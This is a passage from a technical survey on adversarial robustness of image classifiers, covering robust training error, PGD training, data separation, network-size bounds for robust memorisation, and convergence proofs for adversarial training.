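# Near-zero robust training error at large perturbation budgets, and what it says about robustness on new data

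## What robust training error measures, and the two meanings of margin

A classifier is adversarially robust if it keeps its correct answer when someone deliberately alters the input slightly. The classifier is usually a neural network that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to an image. Ordinary training produces networks that do well on unaltered images but fail on copies with changes too small for a person to notice. The usual remedy is to train on altered images. A large enough network can sometimes reach zero robust training error, meaning that no permitted alteration of any training image produces a wrong label. How large the permitted alterations can be before this becomes impossible is a separate question from what zero robust training error implies about images outside the training set.

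### Budgets, losses and errors

The perturbation budget, r, is the largest change the attacker may make to an input, measured in a stated norm. Most work uses one of two norms. The ℓ∞ size of a change is the largest change to any single colour value in the image, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every colour value by up to 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. The ℓ2 size is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to those values.

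Perturbation sizes in the two norms are not comparable. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 colour values. Moving each of them by 8/255 changes the image by 1.74 in ℓ2 norm. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) uses an ℓ2 budget of 128/255 (about 0.5) on the same images, which is less than a third of that change.

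Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, posed robust training as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum. For a network f and training examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), the robust training loss is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le r}\ \ell\big(f(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big),$$

and training looks for weights that make it small. Robust training error is the same expression with ℓ replaced by a count: 1 if the label comes out wrong, 0 if it comes out right. Robust test error is that share on new examples from the same distribution.

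Training minimizes the loss because the error changes in jumps, which gives gradient descent no direction to follow. The usual cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the true label. A misclassified example has a true-label probability of at most one half, so its loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.693. Robust error therefore never exceeds robust loss divided by 0.693. But a network can have zero robust error and a robust loss well above zero, because the true label only has to be more probable than each of the others.

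### Adversarial training with a PGD attack

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network at every training step, so adversarial training approximates it, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). One round with an ℓ∞ budget goes like this:

1. For each training image in the batch, pick a random starting perturbation δ inside the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and move every pixel value by a fixed step α in whichever direction raises the loss.
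3. Clip each entry of δ back into the range from −r to r.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.
5. Treat the perturbed images as ordinary data and take one gradient step on the weights to lower the loss on them.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of 2/255 with r = 8/255. Seven steps could move a pixel by 14/255, so clipping is needed to keep the change within r. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they used 40 steps of 0.01 with r = 0.3.

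### A measured robust error is a lower bound

If PGD finds a perturbation that flips the label, the example is not robust, but a harmful perturbation may still exist when PGD finds none. Robust error measured with an attack is therefore a lower bound on the true robust error, and this caveat matters most when the measured error is near zero. Papers often leave it out. Rice and colleagues, for instance, define robust error as the error rate under a PGD attack. Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, use separate symbols for the robust loss against a particular attacker and the worst-case robust loss over the whole ball. A theorem about the loss against a particular attacker applies to the worst-case loss only if the attacker used in training always finds the worst case.

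The size of the shortfall depends on how thoroughly the attack searches. For one MNIST network at r = 0.3, Mądry and colleagues measured a test error of 4.4% under a single-step attack, 6.8% under 40 steps of PGD from one random start, and 10.7% under 100 steps from 20 starts.

For small networks the true figure is computable. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, used the fact that a network of ReLU units (units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise) is piecewise linear. The question of whether a ball around an image contains a wrongly labelled point then becomes a mixed integer program, and a solver given enough time either returns such a point or proves that there is none. They ran it on MNIST networks with one architecture, each trained for its own ℓ∞ budget:

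| Budget r | Test error found by PGD | Exact test error | Share of the true errors that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 12% |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 20% |

The shortfall grows with the budget. Tjeng and colleagues also found that PGD is far more likely to miss harmful perturbations when the nearest one is only just inside the budget. These networks have 4,804 units each, and their training used a provable upper bound on the robust loss instead of PGD, so the percentages do not carry over to a large adversarially trained network, although PGD would still underestimate robust error there.

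Researchers have partly adjusted how they evaluate robustness. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs two variants of PGD and two attacks of other kinds and counts an example as broken if any of them succeeds. This helps because attacks with similar success rates often succeed on different images. *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard, applies AutoAttack to every entry and still invites attacks tailored to particular defences. These evaluations raise the lower bound on robust error but don't provide an upper bound.

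### Separation belongs to the data, the classifier margin to the network

Writers on robustness use "margin" for two distances. The separation, s, is the smallest distance between two training examples with different labels, and computing it doesn't require a network. The classifier margin of an example is the distance from it to the nearest input at which a given trained network changes its decision. Tjeng and colleagues call this the minimum adversarial distortion. A network has a robust fit if it labels every training example correctly and every classifier margin exceeds r.

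Suppose two images each have a single pixel, one with brightness 0.4 and the label "dark", the other with brightness 0.6 and the label "light". Their ℓ∞ distance is 0.2, so an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can change either image's brightness to 0.5. Whatever label a classifier gives 0.5 is wrong for one of the two images, regardless of its architecture or how long it is trained. With any budget below 0.1, a classifier with its threshold at 0.5 labels both images correctly under attack, because each has a margin of 0.1.

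The general argument is no longer than the example. Let the two closest differently labelled examples lie at distance s. Their midpoint is s/2 from each, so a budget of s/2 or more puts one input inside both balls and makes a perfect robust fit impossible. Suppose instead that r < s/2, and give every input the label of its nearest training example. A perturbed input lies within r of its original and at least s − r from any example with another label, and s − r is larger than r, so the label stays right. The condition **r < s/2** is thus necessary and sufficient for some classifier to fit the training set robustly, in any norm. Whether a neural network of reasonable size can play that part is a further matter, and so is whether training would find it. (Convergence proofs typically ask for more, namely that every pair of examples be well apart whatever their labels.)

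Moving the cut changes the classifier margins but not the separation between the data points. With the cut at 0.55, the dark pixel has a classifier margin of 0.15 and the light one only 0.05. At r = 0.08 the robust training error is then 50%, although the data allow zero. A large separation makes a robust fit possible, but a particular network may or may not achieve it.

Robust training error can still be small if r exceeds s/2. In *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) draw a conflict graph, which links two differently labelled examples whenever their balls overlap. A classifier that gives each input one fixed label can be robustly correct on at most one of two linked examples, so its lowest possible robust training error is the smallest share of examples whose removal leaves no links. If only one pair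 among 50,000 images conflicts, the classifier has to get only one image wrong. Whether near-zero error is possible therefore depends more on the number of close pairs than on the distance between the closest two.

### The separation of standard datasets

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to its nearest differently labelled neighbour in four datasets. These were MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of ImageNet grouped into nine classes). The table compares the minimum distance in each dataset, called the separation, with customary budgets. The last column gives the robustness ratio, which is the budget divided by half the separation.

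| Dataset | Separation s | Limit s/2 | Customary r | Robustness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.27 to 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.30 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.67 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.005 | 0.06 |

Every customary budget is below the limit, so nothing in these training sets rules out a robust fit.

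The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet rows needed some cleaning first. SVHN contains one image twice, once labelled 1 and once labelled 5, so the true minimum distance is zero and no classifier can reach zero error even without an attacker. Another SVHN image of a five is labelled 1 and is very close to a correctly labelled five. Removing these three examples out of 73,257 raises the separation to 0.094. Restricted ImageNet has three images that appear both as a cat and as a dog, plus two very noisy ones. The minimum over tens of thousands of images depends on the closest pair with different labels, but the conflict graph shows that this pair has little effect on the error rate, since the SVHN duplicate forces an error of only about 0.001%.

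Most CIFAR-10 training images are much farther than the minimum distance from any differently labelled image. The average distance to the nearest one is 0.479, more than twice the separation of 0.212. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the labels at random, the separation fell to 0.125, which still leaves a limit of about 0.062, or 16/255. A robust fit at 8/255 therefore exists even for random labels, so its existence alone is not evidence that a network has learned anything about the images.

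### What counts as a large budget

A perturbation budget can be large relative to the data or by convention. It is large relative to the data when the robustness ratio approaches 1. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) finds that the number of parameters a robust fit needs depends on this ratio, not on the budget or the separation alone. By convention, a CIFAR-10 budget is large when it exceeds 8/255 in ℓ∞.

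The two standards disagree quite often. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 16/255 is double the usual one and rare in the literature, but it is only 0.59 of the limit, which is 27/255. On SVHN, the usual 8/255 is already two thirds of the limit, and on MNIST, the 0.3 used by Mądry and colleagues is four fifths of it. In ℓ2, Dai and colleagues report that the lowest possible error on the CIFAR-10 training set is zero at a budget of 2.0, four times the usual 128/255.

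*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) calls the customary budget of 8/255 unrealistically strong, because simple detectors catch nearly all the images that AutoAttack alters by that much. This is a fair point about real attackers, but it doesn't affect whether a network can fit the balls around the training images.

On any image dataset with pixel values between 0 and 1, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn every image uniform grey. The classifier gives that grey image only one label, so its robust accuracy at that budget or above cannot exceed the share of the most common class. Mądry and colleagues use this argument against an earlier defence with a reported accuracy of 70% at a budget of 0.7, a figure measured with a single-step attack.

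### Why the robust case is a question at all

An overparameterised network has many more parameters than it needs to fit its training labels. In ordinary deep learning, such a network usually does well on new data, although classical statistics would predict that it memorises the noise in its training data and does badly. According to Rice and colleagues, the standard practice is to train large networks for as long as possible, often to zero training error, and test performance typically keeps improving after that point. Researchers are still studying why, but the practice is safe enough that few practitioners think about it.

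An ordinary fit constrains the network only at the n training inputs, whereas a robust fit constrains the same network throughout a ball around each input. Mądry and colleagues illustrate the difference with points that a straight line separates easily, though the line cuts through the squares of radius r around them. A boundary that avoids the squares has to bend. The extra bending uses up capacity, and its effect on the boundary where new images fall is not obvious.

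The data do not make failure inevitable there. Yang and colleagues found that every CIFAR-10 test image is at least 0.220 from any training image with a different label, so at budgets below 0.110 no test ball overlaps a differently labelled training ball. They also trained a standard network on CIFAR-10 with the test images included, and it reached 99.99% accuracy under attack at r = 0.031. So some weights are robust on both sets, at least as measured by that attack.

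A learner without the test images has to find such weights from the training set alone. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) warns that the existence of robust classifiers and the success of ordinary learning don't guarantee that it can. Its counterexample is a family of data distributions that each have a perfectly robust classifier, and on which a simple learner reaches perfect ordinary test accuracy. Experiments also give reason for caution, since Rice and colleagues found that robust test error often rises late in adversarial training while the robust training loss is still falling.

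## Proofs that a robust fit exists, and the network size it needs

The nearest-example rule fits the training set robustly at any budget below s/2. The proofs in this area concern how large a neural network must be to do the same. A given size is sufficient if some choice of weights labels every ball correctly, even if no training method would find those weights.

### One bump per training example

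Yu, Gao and Zhang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Memorization with ReLU Neural Networks*, write down such weights explicitly for ℓ∞ budgets. The labels are the whole numbers from 1 to L, the network outputs a single number, and its prediction is the nearest label. Each training example xᵢ, with label yᵢ and d input values, gets its own function:

$$E_i(x)=y_i-\frac{y_i}{s-2r}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\Big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x_{ij}-x_j-r)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_j-x_{ij}-r)\Big].$$

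The sum adds up how far each value of x lies beyond the permitted distance r from the matching value of xᵢ. Inside the ball around xᵢ the sum is zero, so the function equals yᵢ. An input in the ball of a differently labelled example differs from xᵢ by at least s − r in at least one value. The sum is then at least s − 2r, which makes the function zero or negative. The network outputs the largest of these n functions, or zero if they are all negative. In the ball around any training example, this output is the correct label, because the functions for examples with the same label never exceed that label and the others are zero or negative.

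With the two single-pixel images of brightness 0.4 (label 1) and 0.6 (label 2) and a budget of 0.08, the first bump is flat at height 1 between 0.32 and 0.48. The second is flat at height 2 between 0.52 and 0.68 and reaches zero at 0.48. The output passes 1.5 at a brightness of 0.51, so the decision changes there, outside both balls.

The network handles the examples one after another, with two layers for each, and has a depth of 2n + 1. A layer needs d units to pass the input along, 2d to compute the overshoots and one to hold the largest bump so far, which makes the width 3d + 1. Most of the weights are zero, and Yu and colleagues count (n − 1)(12d + 5) + 2 non-zero parameters. For a training set the size of CIFAR-10 (n = 50,000 and d = 3,072), this comes to 1.84 billion non-zero parameters in 100,001 layers. Such a network is impractical to train, but the construction proves that on the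 order of nd parameters are enough for every budget below s/2. An earlier construction by other researchers only worked for budgets up to a quarter of the separation.

The budget affects the size of the parameters but not their number. The steepest bump has slope L/(s − 2r), which for CIFAR-10 is about 67 at a budget of 8/255 and about 1,200 at 26/255, just below the limit of s/2. The weights grow without bound as the budget approaches that limit.

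Building this network takes polynomial time, but finding a small one can be much harder. Yu and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-layer network with two hidden units can fit a given data set robustly. This is a worst-case result for a tiny network, and it is not known whether it extends to networks of ordinary size.

### The capacity bound

Proving a lower bound on network size requires some measure of what a family of networks can do. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a family of two-label classifiers is the largest number of points that can be placed so that the family can label them in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane have VC dimension 3, since they can split the corners of a triangle in all eight ways but cannot split any four points in all sixteen.

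A family that can fit any n separated points with any labels has VC dimension at least n, by definition. Ordinary fitting doesn't require much more than that, because some four-layer architecture with a number of parameters of order n can do it, and its VC dimension is at most of order n log n. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, a paper mainly about whether training converges, proved that robust fitting requires far more. If a family can robustly fit any n points that lie more than 2r apart in ℓ2 norm, its VC dimension is at least of order nd. The proof exhibits about nd/2 points that such a family can label at will:

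1. Choose n/2 cluster centres, each at least 6r from the others.
2. Around every centre place d points, each a tiny distance away along a different coordinate axis.
3. Give all these points any labels whatever. Within a cluster, a flat boundary through the centre has the positive points on one side and the negative points on the other.
4. The cluster is tiny compared with r, so two disjoint balls of radius r fit on either side of the boundary, one containing all the positive points and the other all the negative ones.
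5. Treat the centres of these balls, two per cluster, as n training examples. A classifier that fits them robustly gives every point in the clusters its chosen label.

The balls have to be placed differently for each labelling, which is fine because the family must fit every separated training set. In the CIFAR-10-sized example, nd/2 is 76.8 million, whereas n log n is about 540,000.

Gao and colleagues conclude that wider networks are "in some sense necessary". But more depth can also meet their bound, because depth raises the VC dimension too. A ReLU network with P parameters in H layers has VC dimension at most of order HP log P. At a fixed depth, P must therefore be at least of order nd, up to logarithms. If the depth can grow with P, the VC dimension can reach the order of P², and P need only be of order √(nd), about 12,400 in the example.

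The proof also depends on balls that nearly touch, because both have to reach into a tiny cluster that straddles the boundary. *The Cost of Robustness*, by Kim, Moon and Yun, works out how the argument weakens when the balls are further apart. If the robustness ratio 2r/s is ρ, two balls can split a cluster of only ⌊1/(1 − ρ²)⌋ points in every way, instead of d. At a ratio of 0.9 that is 5 points per cluster, so the guaranteed VC dimension falls from 76.8 million to 125,000. It returns to 76.8 million only when ρ reaches √(1 − 1/d), which is 0.99984 for d = 3,072.

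The usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, 0.5, is far below this. Dai and colleagues found no conflicts among the training images at a budget of 2.0, so the ratio at 0.5 is at most 0.25. At that ratio each cluster has one point, and the argument gives only the requirement for an ordinary fit. The nd bound is correct, but it applies to robust fitting at budgets close to the largest the data allow, so it is weak evidence that fitting at the usual budgets needs more capacity.

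### The width of the first layer

A different argument applies at moderate ratios. A network's first layer multiplies the input by a matrix W, and if W sends two inputs to the same result, no later layer can tell them apart. If the layer has m units and the input has d > m dimensions, W merges many inputs because it sends at least d − m independent directions to zero.

Consider a training set with one label at the origin and the other label at each of the d unit vectors along the axes. The separation is 1, so ρ = 2r. For a robust fit, W must not merge any point in the ball around the origin with any point in the ball around a unit vector. The differences between such points fill a ball of radius 2r around the unit vector, so none of the directions that W erases may come within 2r of a unit vector. But any subspace of dimension d − m passes within √(m/d) of at least one of them. Hence ρ ≤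 √(m/d), and the first layer needs at least ρ²d units. With n examples in d dimensions, the general form in *The Cost of Robustness* is

$$m\ \ge\ \rho^2\min(n-1,\,d).$$

This bound has no unspecified constant, so for d = 3,072 and n = 50,000 it requires at least 192 units at a ratio of 0.25 and 768 at a ratio of 0.5. The widths of the paper's constructions match the bound up to logarithmic factors whenever n exceeds d, so the width needed for ℓ2 is nearly settled.

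The required network size jumps for ℓ∞ perturbations. Yu and colleagues proved that a network narrower than d cannot fit every data set at every budget below s/2, and *The Cost of Robustness* shows that min(n − 1, d) units are already necessary whenever the ratio of the budget to s/2 exceeds one half. The ratio is above one half for the usual SVHN budget (0.67) and the largest usual MNIST budget (0.81), but not for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 (0.30).

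These are worst-case statements because each proof builds a data set that is hard to fit, and real photographs may be easier. Modern image networks would satisfy the width condition anyway. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position of the image, so 64 filters on a CIFAR-10 image give 65,536 outputs, far more than the image's 3,072 input values, from fewer than 2,000 parameters. Because the layer reuses its weights, a parameter count that assumes a separate weight for every connection doesn't apply to it, though the width bound does.

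### When logarithmic width is enough

A year after Yu and colleagues' result, Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025) published a theorem that seems to imply the opposite. In *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization*, they studied how the achievable budget depends on the width k when k is smaller than d. They divide the budget by the whole separation, which gives half of ρ. Converted to ρ, their ℓ2 results are as follows.

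- If 7 ≤ k ≤ d + 5 and ρ ≤ (0.15/√d) · n^(−2/(k−6)), then some network of width k and depth of order nk log k robustly fits any given data set.
- If k ≤ d − 1 and ρ > 4832 · n^(−2/k), then there is a data set that no network of width k can fit robustly, however deep it is.

If the width stays fixed as the training set grows, the largest ratio that a network can guarantee must shrink at least as fast as n^(−2/k). Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, had shown how to fit any n points with very few parameters, in a network of width 12. At that width, the limit set by the second condition shrinks like n^(−1/6), so it halves each time the data grow 64-fold. Increasing the width in proportion to log n is both necessary and sufficient to keep the ratio from shrinking.

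For CIFAR-10-sized data, the factor 1/√d in the first condition caps the ratio at about 0.0027, at any width the theorem allows. At a ratio of 0.001, a width of 28 is enough for all 50,000 images. At 0.5, the first-layer bound requires at least 768 units. The results are compatible because they hold at different ratios. The achievable budget in the logarithmic theorem doesn't shrink as n grows, but it does shrink as the number of input values grows.

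The reason is that, in both constructions for small ratios, the narrow network starts by projecting the data from d dimensions down to k. This projection multiplies typical distances between examples by about √(k/d), while the balls around them keep their radius. Going from 3,072 dimensions to 12 brings the examples about 16 times closer, so balls that were far apart may overlap. Egosi and colleagues show that a suitable projection keeps the balls disjoint if they were small enough to begin with.

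Their impossibility result is much weaker in practice than its form suggests. With the constant of 4832 and n = 50,000, it rules out only networks of width 1 or 2.

### The parameter count as the ratio rises

An ordinary fit of n points needs on the order of √n parameters, up to logarithms, and Vardi and colleagues showed that this is achievable. For 50,000 images, √n is only 224. Fifty thousand labels from ten classes contain about 166,000 bits of information, so each of 224 weights would have to store roughly 740 bits. The construction packs the labels into the digits of extremely precise weights, and Vardi and colleagues prove that any network with far fewer parameters than examples needs that kind of precision.

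*The Cost of Robustness* extends this trick to small balls. The construction projects the data to about log n dimensions, divides that space into numbered grid cells, and stores a table from cell numbers to labels in the compact form that Vardi and colleagues devised. If each ball fits inside one cell, every perturbed copy of an image has the same cell number and receives the same label. A robust fit then increases the required network size by at most logarithmic factors. This requires ρ to be at most 1/(5n√d).

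Larger balls cross the borders between cells. A ReLU network is continuous, so its computed cell number cannot jump at a border and is wrong in a thin band along it. The construction handles the examples in groups, shifts the grid to suit each group, and makes the bands as thin as desired. It guarantees that a random point in any training ball almost certainly gets the right label. An attacker would aim for the remaining slivers of wrong labels, though. For zero robust training error with ReLU units in this middle range, the available guarantee is the larger count of order n that follows from the construction of Egosi and colleagues. (Adding units that switch abruptly between two values removes the slivers at no extra cost.)

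When the ratio ρ exceeds 1/(5√d), projecting to log n dimensions would make the balls overlap. The construction therefore keeps a number of dimensions proportional to ρ²d, and the parameter count grows with the square of that number. The upper bounds below omit logarithmic factors, constants and an additive d for the input connections. They apply to ℓ2 budgets and count every weight of a fully connected network, including weights equal to zero.

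| Robustness ratio ρ | The same range for n = 50,000, d = 3,072 | Parameters that suffice for any data set |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/(5n√d) | Up to 0.00000007 | √n |
| From there to 1/(5√d) | Up to 0.0036 | n · d^(1/4) · ρ^(1/2) with slivers of error, n without |
| Above 1/(5√d) | Above 0.0036 | n · d² · ρ⁴ |

The matching lower bound combines the first-layer argument with the refined VC argument. For some data set, any robust fit needs a number of parameters of order

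$$\big(\rho^2\min(n,d)+1\big)\,d\;+\;\min\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}},\,\sqrt d\Big)\sqrt n .$$

With every hidden constant and logarithm set to 1, and the additive d put back, the formulas give these figures for 50,000 examples with 3,072 input values:

| Ratio ρ | First-layer units needed | Parameters needed | Parameters that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00000001 | 1 | 3,300 | 3,300 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 3,300 | 15,000 with slivers, 53,000 without |
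| 0.1 | 31 | 98,000 | 47 million |
| 0.25 | 192 | 590,000 | 1.8 billion |
| 0.5 | 768 | 2.4 million | 29 billion |
| 0.9 | 2,489 | 7.6 million | 310 billion |

Only the column of first-layer units is free of unknown constants. The parameter figures show how the bounds grow, not how large actual networks are. At a ratio of 0.0036, where the second and third ranges meet, the second formula gives about 22,000 parameters and the third gives 80. A robust fit at a slightly larger ratio is also one at a slightly smaller ratio, so the true requirement cannot fall as the ratio grows. The missing constants and logarithms must therefore account for a factor of several hundred.

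Even so, constants alone cannot explain the gap between the columns. In the third range, the upper bound exceeds the lower by a factor of about nρ², which is 12,500 at a ratio of 0.5. When d is at least comparable to n, *The Cost of Robustness* gives matching bounds for every ratio. Image data sets usually have many more examples than input values, and for them the exact network size needed for a robust fit at moderate ratios is unknown.

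Much of the upper figure comes from counting parameters that are zero. The one-bump-per-example network has 1.84 billion non-zero parameters at any ratio, but its total including zeros is of order nd², or 470 billion. According to *The Cost of Robustness*, the broad pattern that robustness needs no extra parameters at small ratios, and more of them as the ratio rises, still holds if one counts only non-zero weights.

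The lower column is therefore the informative one for large ratios. Its values grow in proportion to ρ² once the first-layer term dominates. For photographs, that term is much larger than the VC term, which contributes at most about 12,400 parameters here. No proof so far rules out that a fully connected network with a few million parameters could fit every ball in a hard data set of this size at a ratio of 0.5. These results cover only balls around finitely many training examples, and being robust on every possible input from two classes can take exponentially many parameters.

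### The law of robustness

Another result with the product nd in it often appears next to these. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked how many parameters a network needs to fit noisy data smoothly. Their measure of smoothness is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in the output to the ℓ2 size of the change in the input that caused it. If a model with P parameters fits n noisy examples noticeably better than the noise level, then with high probability

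$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \sqrt{\frac{nd}{P}},$$

up to logarithms and a factor that depends on the noise. A model with a Lipschitz constant near 1 therefore needs about nd parameters, which is 154 million in the example. With a hundredth of that number, the Lipschitz constant must be at least about 10.

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) lists the theorem's three assumptions. First, the labels must contain noise, so that the input doesn't fully determine them. Second, the parameters must be of limited size, and the output must depend smoothly on them. Third, the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, or be a mixture of distributions that do. Isoperimetry means that any smooth function of a random input is nearly constant. Specifically, a function with Lipschitz constant L differs from its average by more than t with probability at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)),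 for a constant c.

The proof is easiest to follow with coin-flip labels of 0 and 1. Isoperimetry prevents a smooth function from taking the value 0 on a large share of inputs and the value 1 on another large share, so at least one of those sets has probability below about exp(−d/L²). For the function to fit the labels, about n/2 of the training inputs must fall in that rare set, and the chance of this for a particular function is about exp(−nd/L²). A smoothly parametrised family with P bounded parameters contains roughly exp(P) functions that differ appreciably. For one of them to fit the labels, P has to be at least of order nd/L².

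Robust memorisation is a weaker requirement than a smooth fit. The label must be right throughout each ball, but the output can change however steeply between balls. In the two-pixel example, the bump network's output rises with a slope of 50 between brightness 0.48 and 0.52, whereas a straight line through the two labels has a slope of 5. Both networks are robust at a budget of 0.08, but only the straight line is smooth. This is why a robust fit at a small ratio is possible with about √n parameters, while a smooth fit of noisy labels needs about nd.

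Smoothness implies robustness. If the labels are −1 and 1 and a network fits them with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r, no perturbation smaller than r can change the sign of its output. Yu and colleagues use this for a second construction, in which the output is a tent-shaped function centred on the nearest training example. It has the smallest possible Lipschitz constant, 2/s, and on the order of nd log d non-zero parameters. One such network is robust at every budget below s/2, and its weights stay bounded near the limit. They also prove that the converse can fail for networks of a fixed size. On some data set, a two-layer architecture can fit robustly at every budget below s/2 but cannot meet the smoothness condition at some of those budgets. Their Lipschitz constant is for ℓ∞ and Bubeck and Sellke's is for ℓ2, so the agreement of the two parameter counts near nd is only suggestive.

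The law's assumptions limit what one can conclude about image classifiers. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) points out that the original law concerns regression, where the model predicts a number, and that isoperimetry improves on a standard concentration bound only when the Lipschitz constant is below about √d. At that value the formula requires about n parameters, no more than an ordinary fit of bounded precision. The law also doesn't apply when the image fully determines the label, which is nearly true of carefully labelled photographs. It weakens for networks that encode labels in the digits of their weights, because a tiny change in one weight can alter thousands of predictions. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) revisits the two-layer case without limiting the size of the weights.

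## Proofs that adversarial training finds a robust fit

The constructions so far set a network's weights by hand, whereas adversarial training starts from random weights and follows gradients. Gao and colleagues first proved that adversarial training can reach a robust fit in extremely wide networks, and Zhang and colleagues greatly reduced the required width the following year. Both proofs build on an existing theory of why ordinary training reaches zero loss, but the central step of that theory fails when the training inputs are attacked.

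### Why the usual argument fails

In ordinary training, the inputs stay fixed while the weights change. If the network is much wider than the number of training examples, small changes to its random starting weights can move the n training outputs in any combination of directions. So while any error remains, the gradient is large enough that the next step removes a fixed share of it, and the loss reaches zero before the weights have moved far.

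In adversarial training the inputs change too, because the attack computes new perturbations after every update, and these can jump. Suppose the ball around an image contains two separate regions of high loss, and PGD climbs into one or the other depending on the gradient at its starting point. A tiny change in the weights can send PGD into the lower region, so the loss it finds drops suddenly although the network is almost the same. As Gao and colleagues point out, the loss against a given attack need not even be continuous in the weights, so the standard analysis doesn't apply. (The true worst-case loss is continuous, but training only approximates it.)

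### The attacker as an opponent

The fix comes from online learning, the study of repeated decisions against an opponent. In each round t, a learner chooses weights W_t. The opponent then picks a loss function L_t, and the learner incurs the loss L_t(W_t) and takes a gradient step of size η. Adversarial training has this form if L_t(W) is the loss of a network with weights W on the images that the attack perturbed against W_t.

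Now compare the learner with any fixed set of weights W\*. If g_t is the gradient in round t, the step changes the squared distance to W\* as follows:

$$\|W_{t+1}-W^*\|^2=\|W_t-W^*\|^2-2\eta\,\langle g_t,\,W_t-W^*\rangle+\eta^2\|g_t\|^2 .$$

If L_t is convex, the inner product is at least L_t(W_t) − L_t(W\*). Whenever the learner pays noticeably more than W\* would have paid, its step therefore brings it closer to W\*. This cannot go on for long, because a distance cannot fall below zero. Adding up T rounds, with G as the largest gradient norm, gives

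$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[L_t(W_t)-L_t(W^*)\big]\ \le\ \frac{\|W_0-W^*\|^2}{2\eta T}+\frac{\eta G^2}{2}.$$

With a suitable step size, the right-hand side shrinks like 1/√T. The derivation assumes nothing about how the opponent picks L_t, so the bound still holds if the attack changes abruptly between steps.

L_t(W\*) is the loss of the network W\* on perturbations that the attack aimed at a different network. Those perturbations are still within the budget, so this loss is at most the worst-case robust loss of W\*. If W\* is robust, the average loss under attack during training must therefore also become small. It remains to prove that the losses are nearly convex in the weights and that a robust W\* lies close enough to the starting point.

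### Near its start, a wide network is almost linear

The usual losses are convex in the network's output, so they would be convex in the weights if the output were linear in the weights. ReLU units spoil this by switching on and off. Zhang and colleagues compare a two-layer network of width m with a copy whose switches stay in their starting positions:

$$g_W(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}a_j\,\langle W_j-W_j^{(0)},\,x\rangle\cdot\mathbf 1\big[\text{unit } j \text{ is on for } x \text{ at the start}\big].$$

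The copy is linear in W. If no unit's weight vector moves by more than R/m^(2/3), for some R, the outputs of the network and its copy differ by at most order R²/m^(1/6). Each weight vector moves so little that very few units switch, but the movements add up to a substantial change in the output. Halving the bound takes 64 times as many units.

Proofs for ordinary training only need this approximation to hold at the n training inputs. In adversarial training it has to hold at all inputs simultaneously, because an attacker can pick any input within the budget. The standard method is to cover the input space with a fine grid of about exp(d log m) points and add up the probabilities of failure at each point. With the failure probabilities known from ordinary training, the sum stays small only if the width m is exponential in d. Zhang and colleagues proved a much smaller failure probability of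 about exp(−m^(1/3)) per point, so a width of order d³ is enough, up to logarithmic factors.

Gao and colleagues proved a similar result for ReLU networks with H layers, where training pulls the weights back after each step into a region of radius R/√m around their starting values. If the width is at least of order R⁹H¹⁶/ε⁷ and d², then within about R²H²/ε² steps the loss under attack comes within ε of the lowest worst-case robust loss in that region. Doubling the depth multiplies the first of these width requirements by 65,536. They attribute this to their analysis, which makes no use of what extra layers can do. Practitioners don't pull the weights back, and Gao and colleagues conjecture that the step is unnecessary. Their proof for two-layer networks with smooth units doesn't use it, and neither does Zhang and colleagues' proof for two-layer ReLU networks.

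### A robust network close to the start

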